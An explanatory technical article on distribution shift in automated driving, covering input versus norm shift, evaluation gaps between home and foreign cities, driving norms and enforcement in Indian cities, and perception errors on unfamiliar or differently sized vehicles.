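# Distribution shift in automated driving: moving a driving model from orderly traffic to a country with different driving norms

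## Driving systems, planners and distribution shift

An automated driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle. Most current systems learn at least part of this from recordings of human driving, which reflect the driving habits of the cities where they were made. Some of what the software learned is no longer true in a country where people drive differently. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the situations in a model's training data differ from those in which it is used.

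At a busy junction in a country that drives on the right, a car turning left has to cross the oncoming stream if both directions have a green light and there is no separate arrow. If oncoming cars in the training city arrive in groups with gaps between them, and drivers occasionally slow to let someone across, the planner (the part of the system that chooses the vehicle's manoeuvre and path) can learn to wait at the line for a gap of several seconds. In a new city, a mixed stream of motorcycles, buses and cars may never leave a gap that long, and local drivers cross by creeping forward until the oncoming riders steer around them. The planner may then wait through more than one green phase without turning. The system may also treat a bus that slows briefly for a pothole as yielding, and start across in front of it while it is still moving.

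*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports milder forms of both failures. The planners were trained on US and Singaporean data and run in simulations built from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco. In an unprotected left turn, several planners failed to account for oncoming traffic. In a right turn through a crowd of pedestrians, two planners drove on and collided, while another never committed to moving.

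### The parts of a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception uses camera, radar or laser data to identify the area where the vehicle can drive and to list objects with their types, positions and speeds. Prediction uses that list to forecast where each road user will be over the next several seconds. Planning uses the forecasts and the route to produce a path for the ego vehicle, the one the system controls. A control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Detailed maps often support the whole chain.

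*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction scenario as the tracks of all observed road users, a map, and a note of whose movements the model must forecast. It splits each track at the last observed moment. The model receives everything before the split and estimates the rest. In one public dataset, each part lasts five seconds.

At a junction, the perception module might detect a bus 30 metres away moving at walking pace, the prediction module might estimate a 70% chance that it stops, and the planner might then move the car forward. The planner receives no information showing that the 70% estimate is based on buses in another city.

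End-to-end models merge these steps. The name once meant a single network that turned a camera image into a steering command. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that current models usually keep some internal structure, such as a bird's-eye map or a set of tracked objects, and are end-to-end because they are trained jointly towards the final driving plan. UniAD, an influential example, organises detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around that plan. Joint training helps the modules work together, but it makes a fault harder to locate because an assumption about how other drivers behave is no longer confined to one replaceable part.

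Who catches a mistake depends on the kind of product. With driver assistance, a person sits at the wheel, watches the road and must be ready to step in at any moment. SAE International, which publishes the usual 0-to-5 scale of automation, places these systems at Level 2 and below. At Level 3, the system drives and a person takes over when alerted. At Level 4, nobody has to watch, and the system must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, usually a stop, when it can no longer drive safely. In the left-turn scene, a supervising driver would probably lose patience and press the accelerator. A driverless car might stop halfway across the oncoming lanes, where another vehicle could hit it.

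### Rule-based, imitation and reinforcement-learning planners

A rule-based planner follows formulas that engineers wrote. PDM-Closed, which won a planning competition on the nuPlan dataset, sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that computes acceleration from the vehicle's own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which that gap closes. Its behaviour is easy to inspect, but its margins are hand-tuned, and a following distance that suits Las Vegas may keep a car waiting indefinitely elsewhere.

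Imitation learning trains a planner to copy recorded human driving. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) represents such a planner as a model q(y|x; θ), the probability that an expert driver facing scene x would follow path y. Training picks the parameters θ that maximise the average of log q(y|x; θ) over the recorded pairs of scenes and paths. This objective rewards the planner for driving like the recorded drivers and has no separate term for safety. The model still ranks paths in an unfamiliar scene, and Filos and colleagues warned that it can give a catastrophic path a confident score. Small deviations also take the vehicle into situations that the recordings hardly cover, where the planner makes further errors.

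In reinforcement learning, a planner learns by trial and error in a simulator to earn a numerical reward, instead of by copying drivers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple reward that gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. It trains by self-play, in which copies of one planner drive all the vehicles and learn from interacting with each other. A planner trained by reinforcement learning does not directly inherit the habits of recorded drivers, but it learns what to expect from the traffic in the simulator. If the simulated drivers always brake for a car that edges into the junction, the planner will learn to edge in.

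Many systems combine the approaches. Wang and colleagues start from an imitation planner and train it further, with a penalty for deviating too far from the original. PLUTO, one of the planners in *Shift & Drift*, adds a rule-based layer that corrects the output of an imitation model.

### Input shift and norm shift

Let x stand for a scene: the road, the vehicles, their positions and recent movements. Let y stand for what people do next. The training data follow a joint distribution, which factors as

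p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x).

The first factor gives how often each kind of scene occurs, and the second gives the behaviour that follows. Either can differ between the source, where the data came from, and the target, where the vehicle will drive.

In an input shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them. In driving, an example is a system that encounters a three-wheeled taxi when its training data contain none. If the taxi moves much as any small, slow vehicle would, the difficulty is in recognising it, and once the system does so, its predictions of how the taxi will move still hold.

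In a norm shift, also called conditional shift or concept shift, the scene looks the same but people act differently in it, so p(y|x) changes. In the left-turn example, with invented numbers, 90 of 100 oncoming drivers in the source brake when a turning car's nose crosses the line, compared with 20 of 100 in the target. A planner trained in the source that starts across whenever it expects yielding with a probability of at least 80% will start every time in both places. In the target it will be wrong four times out of five, even though every object is familiar and the camera images look normal. If the numbers were reversed, the planner would wait even when drivers were ready to yield.

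Here y stands for the movements of other road users when the model is a predictor, and for the human driver's path when it is an imitation planner. A change in driving norms alters both, because local drivers adjust their own turns to what they expect from oncoming traffic. A planner trained in another country can therefore mispredict other road users and also copy a way of turning that doesn't work locally.

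*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of a different learning task, calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any model that learns from examples, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outputs. According to the paper, the model therefore needs information about the new relation, possibly as new labelled examples. But driving norms are unlikely to differ arbitrarily between two countries. Drivers nearly everywhere try to avoid hitting each other, so a planner may be able to carry over a good deal of what it has learned.

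The boundary between the two shifts also depends on what x includes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States. If the input includes the region, one model can in principle learn the right names for every region. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-signal controller that also lacks relevant information. It receives only the current number of vehicles in each lane, and when traffic patterns change, the same count can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes. A driving model given the country it was in, or an hour of observations of local drivers, would have a richer x and a smaller norm shift, provided that it had learned from its training data how to use that information.

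Moving abroad brings both shifts at once. Wang and colleagues list road geometry, traffic rules and interaction patterns among the differences between cities. These factors are hard to separate in experiments, and Canevaro and colleagues leave the individual effects of road layout, crowding and regional norms to future work. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) comes closer by testing predictors once on unseen cities and weather and once on behaviour, but it creates the behavioural shift by deleting left turns, right turns and fast driving from the training set. This changes p(y|x), but it is only a stand-in for different driving norms because the people in the recordings respond to one another exactly as before.

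### High scores at home

Developers usually judge a model on held-out data, which are recordings they set aside before training. If they choose these recordings at random, the held-out set follows the same p(x, y) as the training set, so the score estimates the model's average performance in the source. A larger held-out set makes this estimate more precise but no closer to the model's performance in the target.

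Navarro and colleagues compared prediction errors under a random split and under a distribution shift, using about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. With the random split, the average error in the predicted final position was only 0.6% higher on test data than on validation data. They then held out the 15% of scenarios with the most road users who had no bearing on the ego vehicle's behaviour, and deleted those road users from the test scenes. The error rose by 21%, although ideally the deletions would not have changed the forecast for the ego vehicle.

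Held-out data can also mislead by containing the same streets as the training data. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, lie within four metres of a training scene. They split the data again so that training and test areas did not overlap, then compared models trained on each split, using scenes that neither had seen. With the new split, the three models with sensors lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points out of 100. A baseline that receives only the car's own motion, and so cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5. For DiffusionDrive, which lost the most, the gap was 6.9 points where a drive in the old training set had passed the same spot and 0.7 elsewhere. Some models also drew road layouts that no camera could see.

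In a contrary result, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from one model's training data and found no drop in the model's score on a benchmark with partly re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the test on the original recordings with two other models, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. It remains unclear whether memorised streets also inflate scores on re-rendered scenes. Keeping training and test streets separate within the same four cities mostly tests models in new places with familiar driving habits. A change of country can lower scores far more. In *Shift & Drift*, the Diffusion Planner's score fell from 89.87 on the usual validation set to 21.50 in Munich.

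### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test shows the model a recorded scene and compares its plan with what the human driver did, often by measuring the average distance between the two paths in metres. The plan never moves the vehicle. In a closed-loop test, usually run in simulation, the vehicle follows the plan, so the next scene depends on what the planner has just done.

Guan and colleagues explain why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. An open-loop test keeps returning the model to situations that a competent human reached, so the model doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, as it does in a closed-loop test. Open-loop scoring by distance from the recorded path also penalises safe alternatives, and a replayed bus cannot brake, swerve or refuse to yield in response to the plan. A weakness of closed-loop results is that they depend on the simulator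 and on the controller that carries out the plan.

Open-loop and closed-loop results can differ greatly. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), extra training on generated dangerous scenes greatly improved UniAD's open-loop results but lowered its collision rate in a closed-loop simulator only from 66.7% to 65.2%. The same training method cut the collision rate of another planner, SparseDrive, from 52.7% to 28.2%. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that DiffusionDrive had a closed-loop collision rate of 38.8% after training on the data that gave it the best open-loop results on an adversarial test, compared with 37.5% for the original planner.

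In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), an open-loop study of transfer from Boston to Singapore, SparseDrive's path error grew from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts, while its collision rate stayed at or below 0.51%. Wang and colleagues tested an imitation planner in closed loop on the same Boston-to-Singapore transfer, and it reached its goal in 42% of scenarios. The models and measures differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the first result alone would suggest a far milder problem than the second.

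Closed-loop simulation does not automatically test for a norm shift, because someone has to choose how the other simulated vehicles drive. The nuPlan simulator offers two modes. In one, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. In the other, a car-following formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controls them. Canevaro and colleagues replayed human drives in both modes. The human drives had no at-fault collisions when the other vehicles followed their recordings. When the formula controlled those vehicles, the share of scenarios without at-fault collisions fell to about 78%, although the human paths were identical. Part of this drop is an artefact, since a replayed human cannot react when another vehicle departs from its recorded movements. Still, the model of the other drivers can determine the result, and one car-following formula cannot represent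 the driving habits of every country.

### Operational design domain and dense mixed traffic

Developers limit their claims by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to drive. An ODD might specify certain streets, a top speed, dry weather and a range of traffic densities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) holds that when the operating domain changes, the ODD description must cover the new one. But most ODD entries describe scenes, so they constrain p(x) but not p(y|x). A car can therefore be within its ODD at a junction where nobody yields the way drivers did in its training data.

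An ODD that did mention conduct would need a usable description of it, and "dense mixed traffic" is more useful than the popular "chaotic". In such traffic, many kinds of road user share the road, keep to lanes loosely and negotiate priority as they go. Their behaviour has regularities, even where these differ from the written law. The creeping left turn, for example, works because drivers can rely on oncoming riders to steer around the car. If behaviour were close to random, as "chaotic" implies, local data would be of little help to a predictor, and local drivers could hardly anticipate each other well enough to get through a junction.

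*Shift & Drift* supports this indirectly. When Canevaro and colleagues scored the recorded human drives in their new cities with nuPlan's default thresholds, the average score fell from about 90 to 65, mainly because safe manoeuvres were counted as violations. They therefore lowered the minimum time to collision from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds and let vehicles stray up to 3 metres outside the drivable area, instead of 0.3. Passing thresholds that were chosen so that human drivers would pass doesn't prove that those drivers were safe, though the team had already removed recordings with at-fault collisions. The recordings came mostly from German streets, which are not usually considered chaotic. If the default thresholds wrongly penalise ordinary driving in Stuttgart, a low score in denser traffic is weak evidence that people there drive without rules.

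## How driving behaviour and enforcement differ between countries

A driving norm is what drivers in a place do and expect of each other, whatever the law requires. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "driving culture" in much the same sense, to mean an informal collective pattern that sometimes conflicts with traffic regulations. Norms are difficult to measure because two places rarely differ only in how people drive.

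Lu and colleagues compared highway recordings from Germany, China and the United States. German vehicles mostly travelled at 15 to 45 m/s (54 to 162 km/h). The team also fitted models to the Chinese and American recordings. These models matched the recordings closely and mostly drove at 0 to 25 m/s (0 to 90 km/h). But the recordings come from different roads, so the lower speeds may reflect congestion or speed limits rather than driving habits. Sideways speeds hardly differed, reaching about 0.3 m/s in Germany and 0.25 m/s in the other two countries.

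### Vehicle mix and spacing in Indian cities

India has about 185 motorised two-wheelers and 34 cars per 1,000 people, according to the ministry figures in *Eyes on the Road* (2026), but the mix on the road varies between cities. *Beyond Lanes* (Agrawal, Asaithambi and colleagues, 2026) used drones to track 5,891 vehicles on a six-lane main road in Chennai over 36 minutes of a June morning in 2023. About 71% were two-wheelers, 20% cars and 7% auto-rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis). Two-wheelers made up only 31% to 45% of vehicles in six drone datasets from Delhi and neighbouring Noida, published in *Microscopic Vehicle Trajectory Datasets from UAV-collected Video for Heterogeneous, Area-Based Urban Traffic* (Ali, Rao and colleagues, 2025).

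Agrawal and colleagues also measured how closely drivers follow each other. They defined a vehicle's leader as the nearest one ahead that overlapped with it sideways, regardless of lane. They kept only pairs that had travelled at nearly the same speed for three seconds, because a gap measured during braking is a poor guide to the distance a driver prefers. The time gap is the distance to the leader's rear bumper divided by the follower's speed. Its median was 0.49 seconds for two-wheelers, 0.81 for auto-rickshaws and 1.21 for cars. At a standstill, the median minimum gap was 0.55 metres for two-wheelers and 1.32 metres for cars.

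Some of the shortest gaps between a motorcycle and the car ahead may be less dangerous than they look. A rider could hardly react in half a second, but under this definition a motorcycle follows a car even if it only overlaps the car's rear corner, and a rider in that position can often escape sideways.

These figures also allow a rough separation of vehicle mix from conduct. The average gap on a road is

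average gap = Σ p(type) · (average gap for that type).

Agrawal and colleagues report a mean gap for each vehicle type. These gaps average 0.84 seconds with the Chennai vehicle mix and 1.03 seconds with the mix in one of the Delhi datasets (41% cars and 40% two-wheelers). This increase of more than a fifth is an input shift, because only the vehicle mix changes in the calculation. City averages alone can't distinguish it from a norm shift, in which riders or car drivers would change the gap they keep.

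Traffic with loose lane-keeping still follows some patterns. In Delhi and Noida, Ali and colleagues found that cars mostly kept to the side near the central reservation, where traffic is fastest, and two-wheelers stayed closer to the kerb. Cars' sideways accelerations were close to zero, while two-wheelers' varied widely, which is consistent with weaving through gaps. In Chennai, average sideways speeds over small patches of road ranged from 0.3 m/s in one direction to 0.6 m/s in the other when the road was fairly empty, and fell towards zero as it filled up.

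Traffic speed in Chennai depended on the mix of vehicles as well as on density. In one patch with a low density of 0.036 vehicles per square metre, large vehicles took up much of the road's width, left gaps that smaller ones could not reach, and moved at 0.5 m/s. In another patch with more than twice the density, most of the vehicles were two-wheelers and the average speed was 8.6 m/s. A predictor that had learned to estimate speed from density in car traffic would probably get both patches wrong.

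Other regularities seem to hold across countries. Stop-and-go waves, the bands of slow traffic that travel backwards through a jam, moved at 3.7 to 4.6 m/s in Chennai, within the range of about 3.3 to 5.6 m/s that Agrawal and colleagues cite from earlier studies of widely varying traffic. Their own data cover one road on one dry morning, so the gaps they measured are not a reliable guide to those in Hanoi, Cairo or Lagos.

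### METEOR and TRAF

To study yielding or rule-breaking, researchers need labels for what people did as well as their positions. *METEOR* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides 1,250 one-minute clips from dashboard cameras on cars driven in and around Hyderabad, in southern India. The clips contain over 2 million labelled frames and 13 million boxes around road users of 16 types, with up to 40 road users in a single frame.

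Annotators also labelled driving behaviours in METEOR. The traffic violations are running a red light, making an illegal turn, and driving on the wrong side of an undivided road. Other labels cover speeding, zigzagging, sudden or aggressive overtaking, and aggressive lane changes on roads with and without lane markings.

Two of the labels are directly relevant to norm shift. When a pedestrian, cyclist or other slow road user tried to cross in front of a vehicle, annotators marked "yield" if the vehicle slowed or stopped and "cutting" if it interrupted the crossing. In the notation p(y|x), these are two values of y for similar scenes x. Dividing yields by the total of yields and cuttings would estimate the yielding rate, and annotators could apply the same labels to footage from another country.

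Chandra and colleagues chart the number of METEOR clips in which each behaviour occurs, but they do not report its rate. Calculating a red-light compliance rate would also require a count of the drivers who stopped. None of the 13 other datasets in their comparison labels traffic violations, so there is no ready baseline from the United States or Europe. The team also chose outskirts to include rural and unmarked roads, so the clips are not a representative sample of traffic in Hyderabad. Labels such as "aggressive" depend on what an annotator considers normal. Because METEOR has no tracks of surrounding vehicles in a fixed frame of reference, measuring the gaps between them in metres would also require depth estimation.

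Chandra, Bhattacharya and colleagues compiled an earlier dataset, TRAF, from 50 videos of dense traffic in Asian cities (*TraPHic*, 2018). An average frame shows about 20 road users, including five scooters, five pedestrians, nearly four cars and three rickshaws. TRAF gives each one's position, identity number and type but has no behaviour labels, so a researcher would have to infer yielding from the movements.

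The original TRAF paper gives 12,400 frames, while the comparison in METEOR lists 72,000. The original paper also puts the density at almost 4,000 road users per kilometre, but this assumes that the camera sees only five metres of road, so the count per frame is a safer guide.

### Coordination where formal priority is weak

The press feature *Autonomous Driving* (Gateway to Automotive, 2026) describes a video from Bangalore in which scooter riders overtake a car on both sides and cut in front of it to turn, without indicating or making eye contact. Vehicles from the opposite side enter the junction and block it. Nobody honks, and the drivers edge forward until the junction clears. One video can't establish how common this is, but the drivers in this one coordinated mainly through the positions of their vehicles.

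Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why edging forward works. Suppose that two drivers reach a junction without signals at the same time, and each can go or wait. Going saves a driver g seconds if the other waits. If both go, each suffers a loss L, from hard braking or a crash. A driver who believes that the other will wait with probability q does better by going when

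q · g > (1 − q) · L, or equivalently q > L / (g + L).

If L is four times g, the threshold is 80%, the same as for the planner in the earlier left-turn example.

When two drivers meet at a junction, either can go first while the other waits, and both outcomes are stable. The gains and losses don't determine which outcome occurs, but a priority rule does if everyone follows it. Where they don't, drivers need another cue, such as a car whose nose is already in the junction. That car's position makes going first riskier for the other driver, and at walking pace the driver edging forward can still stop.

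The best action depends on what other drivers expect. Edging in works where drivers give way to cars that have already moved, but it may cause a crash where drivers rely on the written rule. *Towards Autonomous Driving in Dense, Heterogeneous, and Unstructured Traffic*, the dissertation that METEOR came from, applies game theory to planning in traffic where many drivers do not follow the rules.

Drivers' expectations of other vehicles may also matter on well-marked American roads. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses recordings from cities including San Francisco and Phoenix to compare the gaps that human drivers accepted when cutting in ahead of each type of vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of automated vehicles, 1.99 metres smaller than ahead of human-driven ones. Drivers may have cut in closer because they expected the automated vehicle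 to give way. But the automated vehicles also left more room behind the vehicle in front, which may have made the closer cut-ins possible. If expectations are the cause, recordings made from human-driven cars will misrepresent how people treat automated ones, even in the same city.

Drivers also use the horn to coordinate. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (2024) lists horn use and lane discipline among the cues that vary between countries and between regions within them, though it relies partly on blogs and expert opinion. Under India's written rule, as summarised in *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), drivers should as far as possible use the horn only when they expect danger, although signs in some places make honking compulsory.

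Few measurements of honking exist. *AClassiHonk* (2024) analyses five minutes of data from three places. Light vehicles produced most of the honks in a residential area, medium vehicles in a marketplace and heavy vehicles on a highway. These are counts, not rates per vehicle, so they may reflect little more than which vehicles were on each road.

### How enforcement changes behaviour

Enforcement changes the penalty a driver can expect for breaking a rule. Running a red light at an empty crossing saves perhaps a minute, and the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability that the police or a camera records the offence. If the fine were 1,000 rupees, the expected penalty would be 1 rupee where one offence in a thousand is recorded, and 900 rupees where a camera records nine in ten. Other drivers adjust to how common red-light running is. They can set off as soon as their own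 light turns green if hardly anyone does it, but it is sensible to look first and start slowly if many do.

Police in Ahmedabad, in western India, launched an automated traffic enforcement system in 2015. *Don't cross that stop line* (2019) reports that it has 6,000 red-light cameras at 130 junctions. Such systems can record violations and issue tickets automatically. The study uses such records to look for repeat offenders and for patterns in where and when violations happen.

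Ticket records alone cannot show whether the cameras improved compliance. They contain no equivalent count from before the cameras, and an increase in tickets could mean more violations or better detection. A before-and-after study would need to count both the drivers who stopped and those who did not. It would also need to compare similar junctions without cameras, because fuel prices, new roads or a police campaign could change behaviour across the city at the same time. A deterrent effect is plausible, but the Ahmedabad figures do not show how large it is.

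If the cameras deter drivers, norms will differ between junctions in the same city. Cross traffic might stop reliably at the 130 junctions with cameras and less reliably at others that look much the same to a driving system. Recordings of a junction would become outdated when a camera was installed there. A developer would then need to know when and where the training data were recorded, and what enforcement was in place.

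### Sorting the differences into input shift and norm shift

Vehicle mix is the clearest input shift. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) describes 26,646 images from traffic cameras in Bengaluru (Bangalore), labelled with 14 vehicle classes, including auto-rickshaws and the tempo-traveller, a van-based minibus. Crowding and small gaps between vehicles are also input shifts to the extent that they appear in the model's input.

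Norm shift includes differences in whether drivers yield to pedestrians, stop at red lights and keep to the correct side of an undivided road. It also includes the meaning of a honk, if honking tends to come before a different manoeuvre in the new country. Spacing belongs to both kinds of shift, because closely packed traffic is part of the scene the model receives, but the model also has to predict whether a motorcyclist will enter a one-metre gap that would stay empty in the source country.

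The two shifts also interact, because what road users do now creates the next scene. In the source country, motorcycles rarely approach on the wrong side of the road because few riders choose to go there. If more riders do so in the target country, this norm shift also produces scenes that the planner's training data hardly contain. Training the perception module to recognise every local vehicle would not remove this problem.

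### Differences within a country

In *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024) measured differences between the four cities in the nuPlan dataset. They simulated the recorded traffic with the Intelligent Driver Model, tried many combinations of its parameters, and kept those that brought the simulated vehicles closest to their recorded positions. The table gives the best fit for each city.

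| City | Minimum gap (m) | Time headway (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Maximum deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Singapore's minimum gap lies outside the range of the three American cities, but its other parameters fall within that range.

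Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that drivers in Boston tailgate more than those in Pittsburgh. The minimum gaps support this, but the formula for the desired gap also adds the time headway multiplied by the speed. At a steady 5 m/s, the Boston values give a desired gap of 1.0 + 1.5 × 5 = 8.5 metres, compared with 4.5 metres for Pittsburgh. The team also compared observed gaps and found smaller ones in Boston, but it measured these from the recording vehicle to the one ahead, so they partly reflect how the recording vehicle's driver behaved.

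The parameters also do not describe driving literally. With a maximum deceleration of 0.5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s would need 100 metres to stop, and drivers in Las Vegas can brake harder than that. The fitted values probably compensate in part for things the formula leaves out, such as lane changes.

Behaviour also varies within each city. When the team fitted the parameters to individual recordings and grouped similar results, the planner worked best with 16 groups for the four cities, and many groups contained recordings from several cities. The team then trained the behaviour model on three cities and tested the planner in the fourth, where its score fell by at most 0.40 points out of 100 when other vehicles could react. This suggests that cities share many driving styles but differ in how common each one is. However, the Intelligent Driver Model also controlled the other vehicles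 in that test, which may have made the new city easier than real traffic would be.

Traffic within India varies at least as visibly. The average speed is 11 km/h in one of the Delhi datasets and 34 to 36 km/h in the other three. Delhi and Chennai also differ in vehicle mix. A model that received only the country as an extra input would have to treat all these roads alike.

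## Perception: vehicles, road layouts and markings missing from the training data

In a new country, the perception module may miss an object, misclassify it, or draw its bounding box at the wrong size or in the wrong place. The planner usually has no independent way to detect these errors. It receives the same input for an empty stretch of road as for one where perception has missed a hand cart.

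### The India Driving Dataset

*IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) is an early measurement of how much accuracy perception loses abroad. The India Driving Dataset contains 10,004 images from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. Annotators outlined and labelled every object and surface, using 34 labels. Many of these match the labels in Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes, but auto-rickshaws, animals, billboards and kerbs are new. To keep the two datasets comparable, the annotators first practised on Cityscapes images until they agreed with the original labels more than 95% of the time. Some Indian vehicles and surfaces fitted no single label, so the team arranged the labels in four levels, from 7 broad categories to 30 narrow ones.

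The usual score for this task is intersection over union (IoU), calculated for each label:

IoU = (pixels in both the predicted and the true region) / (pixels in either region).

Varma and colleagues trained the same network separately on Cityscapes and on the Indian dataset, and averaged its IoU over 16 shared labels. The version trained on Cityscapes scored 76% on Cityscapes and 34% on the Indian images. The version trained on the Indian images scored 70% on them, so their greater difficulty explains only about 6 of the 42 points lost. Most of the rest probably comes from training on European roads, although the Indian dataset also had about twice as many images as Cityscapes. The table compares the two versions on Indian roads.

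| Label | IoU after training on Cityscapes (%) | IoU after training on Indian images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 72 | 92 |
| Car | 58 | 89 |
| Motorcycle | 47 | 80 |
| Person | 30 | 73 |
| Truck | 30 | 79 |
| Bus | 19 | 78 |
| Traffic sign | 19 | 60 |
| Bicycle | 10 | 42 |
| Traffic light | 8 | 38 |

Auto-rickshaws are not among the 16 labels, so the European version's drop was entirely on things it had already learned to recognise. The Indian version scored 49% on Cityscapes. Networks have improved since 2018. The scores alone are also a poor guide to crash risk, because a planner can still avoid a bus if perception outlines only half of it, but not if perception labels the whole bus as a building.

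### Vehicles outside the detector's list of classes

A conventional detector chooses from a fixed list of classes. In a common design, it computes a score z for each class in each candidate region, with "background" as one of the classes, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The detector's class probabilities add up to one, with none reserved for "some other vehicle", so it classifies an auto-rickshaw as a car, a motorcycle or background. If it chooses background, the planner may plot a path straight through the auto-rickshaw unless a separate obstacle check catches it. If it chooses car, the planner will avoid the auto-rickshaw, but the prediction module will predict that it turns and keeps its lane like a car. The detector might also recognise an overloaded cart but leave the protruding load outside the bounding box, so the planner measures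 clearance from the wrong edge.

The class a detector assigns to an object can also change from one video frame to the next. *Eyes on the Road*, which analysed recordings of motorcycle riders in India, gave each tracked object the class it had been assigned most often and corrected unclear cases by hand. A moving car has to act before the track is complete, and nobody can correct its detections by hand as it drives.

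Training on local images helps a detector recognise unfamiliar vehicles. The same researchers further trained a detector on auto-rickshaws after its initial training on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. 92.7% of its auto-rickshaw detections were then correct, but it still missed about a quarter of the auto-rickshaws. A tracker can fill in some of these misses if the detector finds the same vehicle in neighbouring frames. The Drive's *Self-Driving Cars Are Flummoxed by India’s Chaotic Roads* reports that an early test car from the Indian manufacturer Tata could not identify 15% of the vehicles on Indian roads, even with hundreds of reference photographs, partly because owners modify their auto-rickshaws in so many ways.

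Testing on a dataset can fail to show that a detector misses a type of vehicle if the labels omit that type. *Eyes All Around* (2026) presents 5,200 frames of Indian traffic recorded with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. The traffic included auto-rickshaws, but the annotators used only six classes: car, pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist, truck and bus. Unless they labelled auto-rickshaws as one of these, a detector could miss every auto-rickshaw without lowering its score.

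Detectors trained elsewhere also do worse on common vehicles. In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, a detector trained on COCO had a mean average precision of 0.40 for cars, buses and trucks in images from Bengaluru, compared with 0.67 for the same design trained on local images. Mean average precision is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The Bengaluru images come from fixed street cameras, so part of the gap may be due to the unusual viewpoint rather than the country.

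### Familiar vehicles with different dimensions

A driving system must judge a vehicle's size correctly as well as recognise it. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), using PointRCNN, a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around cars in LiDAR data. They trained it separately on five datasets and tested each version on all five. A detection counted only if the predicted and true boxes had an IoU above 0.7, meaning that their shared volume was more than 70% of the total volume they covered together. For clearly visible cars within 30 metres in the American Waymo dataset, average precision was 85.3% after training on Waymo and 11.9% after training on KITTI, which was recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany.

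The German-trained detector had found many of the American cars but drawn their boxes too small. LiDAR reaches only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the hidden part from the cars in its training data. The best-selling vehicle in Germany was a hatchback about 4 metres long, while the American bestseller was a pickup more than 5 metres long. Errors in length, width and height multiply, so a predicted box that lies inside the true one but is 12% too small in each dimension has an IoU of 0.88³ ≈ 0.68, which counts as a miss. Seen from above, the same box has an IoU of 0.88² ≈ 0.77 and counts as a hit. This helps explain why the German-trained detector scored much higher, 45.2%, when the team ignored height.

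To check the explanation, the team gave each detected car its true dimensions but kept the predicted position and direction. Average precision rose from 11.9% to 77.1%. This test relied on the correct answers, which a car on the road would not have, so the team also tried a correction that needs only average sizes:

Δ = average car size in the target − average car size in the source.

They added Δ to the dimensions of every labelled car in the German data and stretched the laser points inside each box to match. They then trained the detector further on these altered scenes. Average precision rose to 53.3%, closing 56% of the gap to the Waymo-trained version without using any labelled American scenes. They suggested taking the average car sizes from vehicle registration offices or sales data.

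Adding Δ directly to the detector's output worked much less well, giving 16.2%. The detector had already adjusted partly to the larger cars, so adding Δ often made the predicted sizes too large. Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes raised the score to 70.9%, 80% of the way to the local version's score.

A planner given the wrong dimensions for a vehicle misjudges the space around it. If perception boxes a 5.3-metre pickup as 4 metres long, the planner may pull back in 1.3 metres too early when overtaking it. A detector trained on large vehicles can make the opposite error and overestimate the size of small ones. In the Chennai traffic described earlier, the median minimum gap in front of a stationary car was 1.32 metres. An error of 1.3 metres would reduce that gap to almost nothing, and the planner could mistake a queue with room to edge through for a solid line of vehicles.

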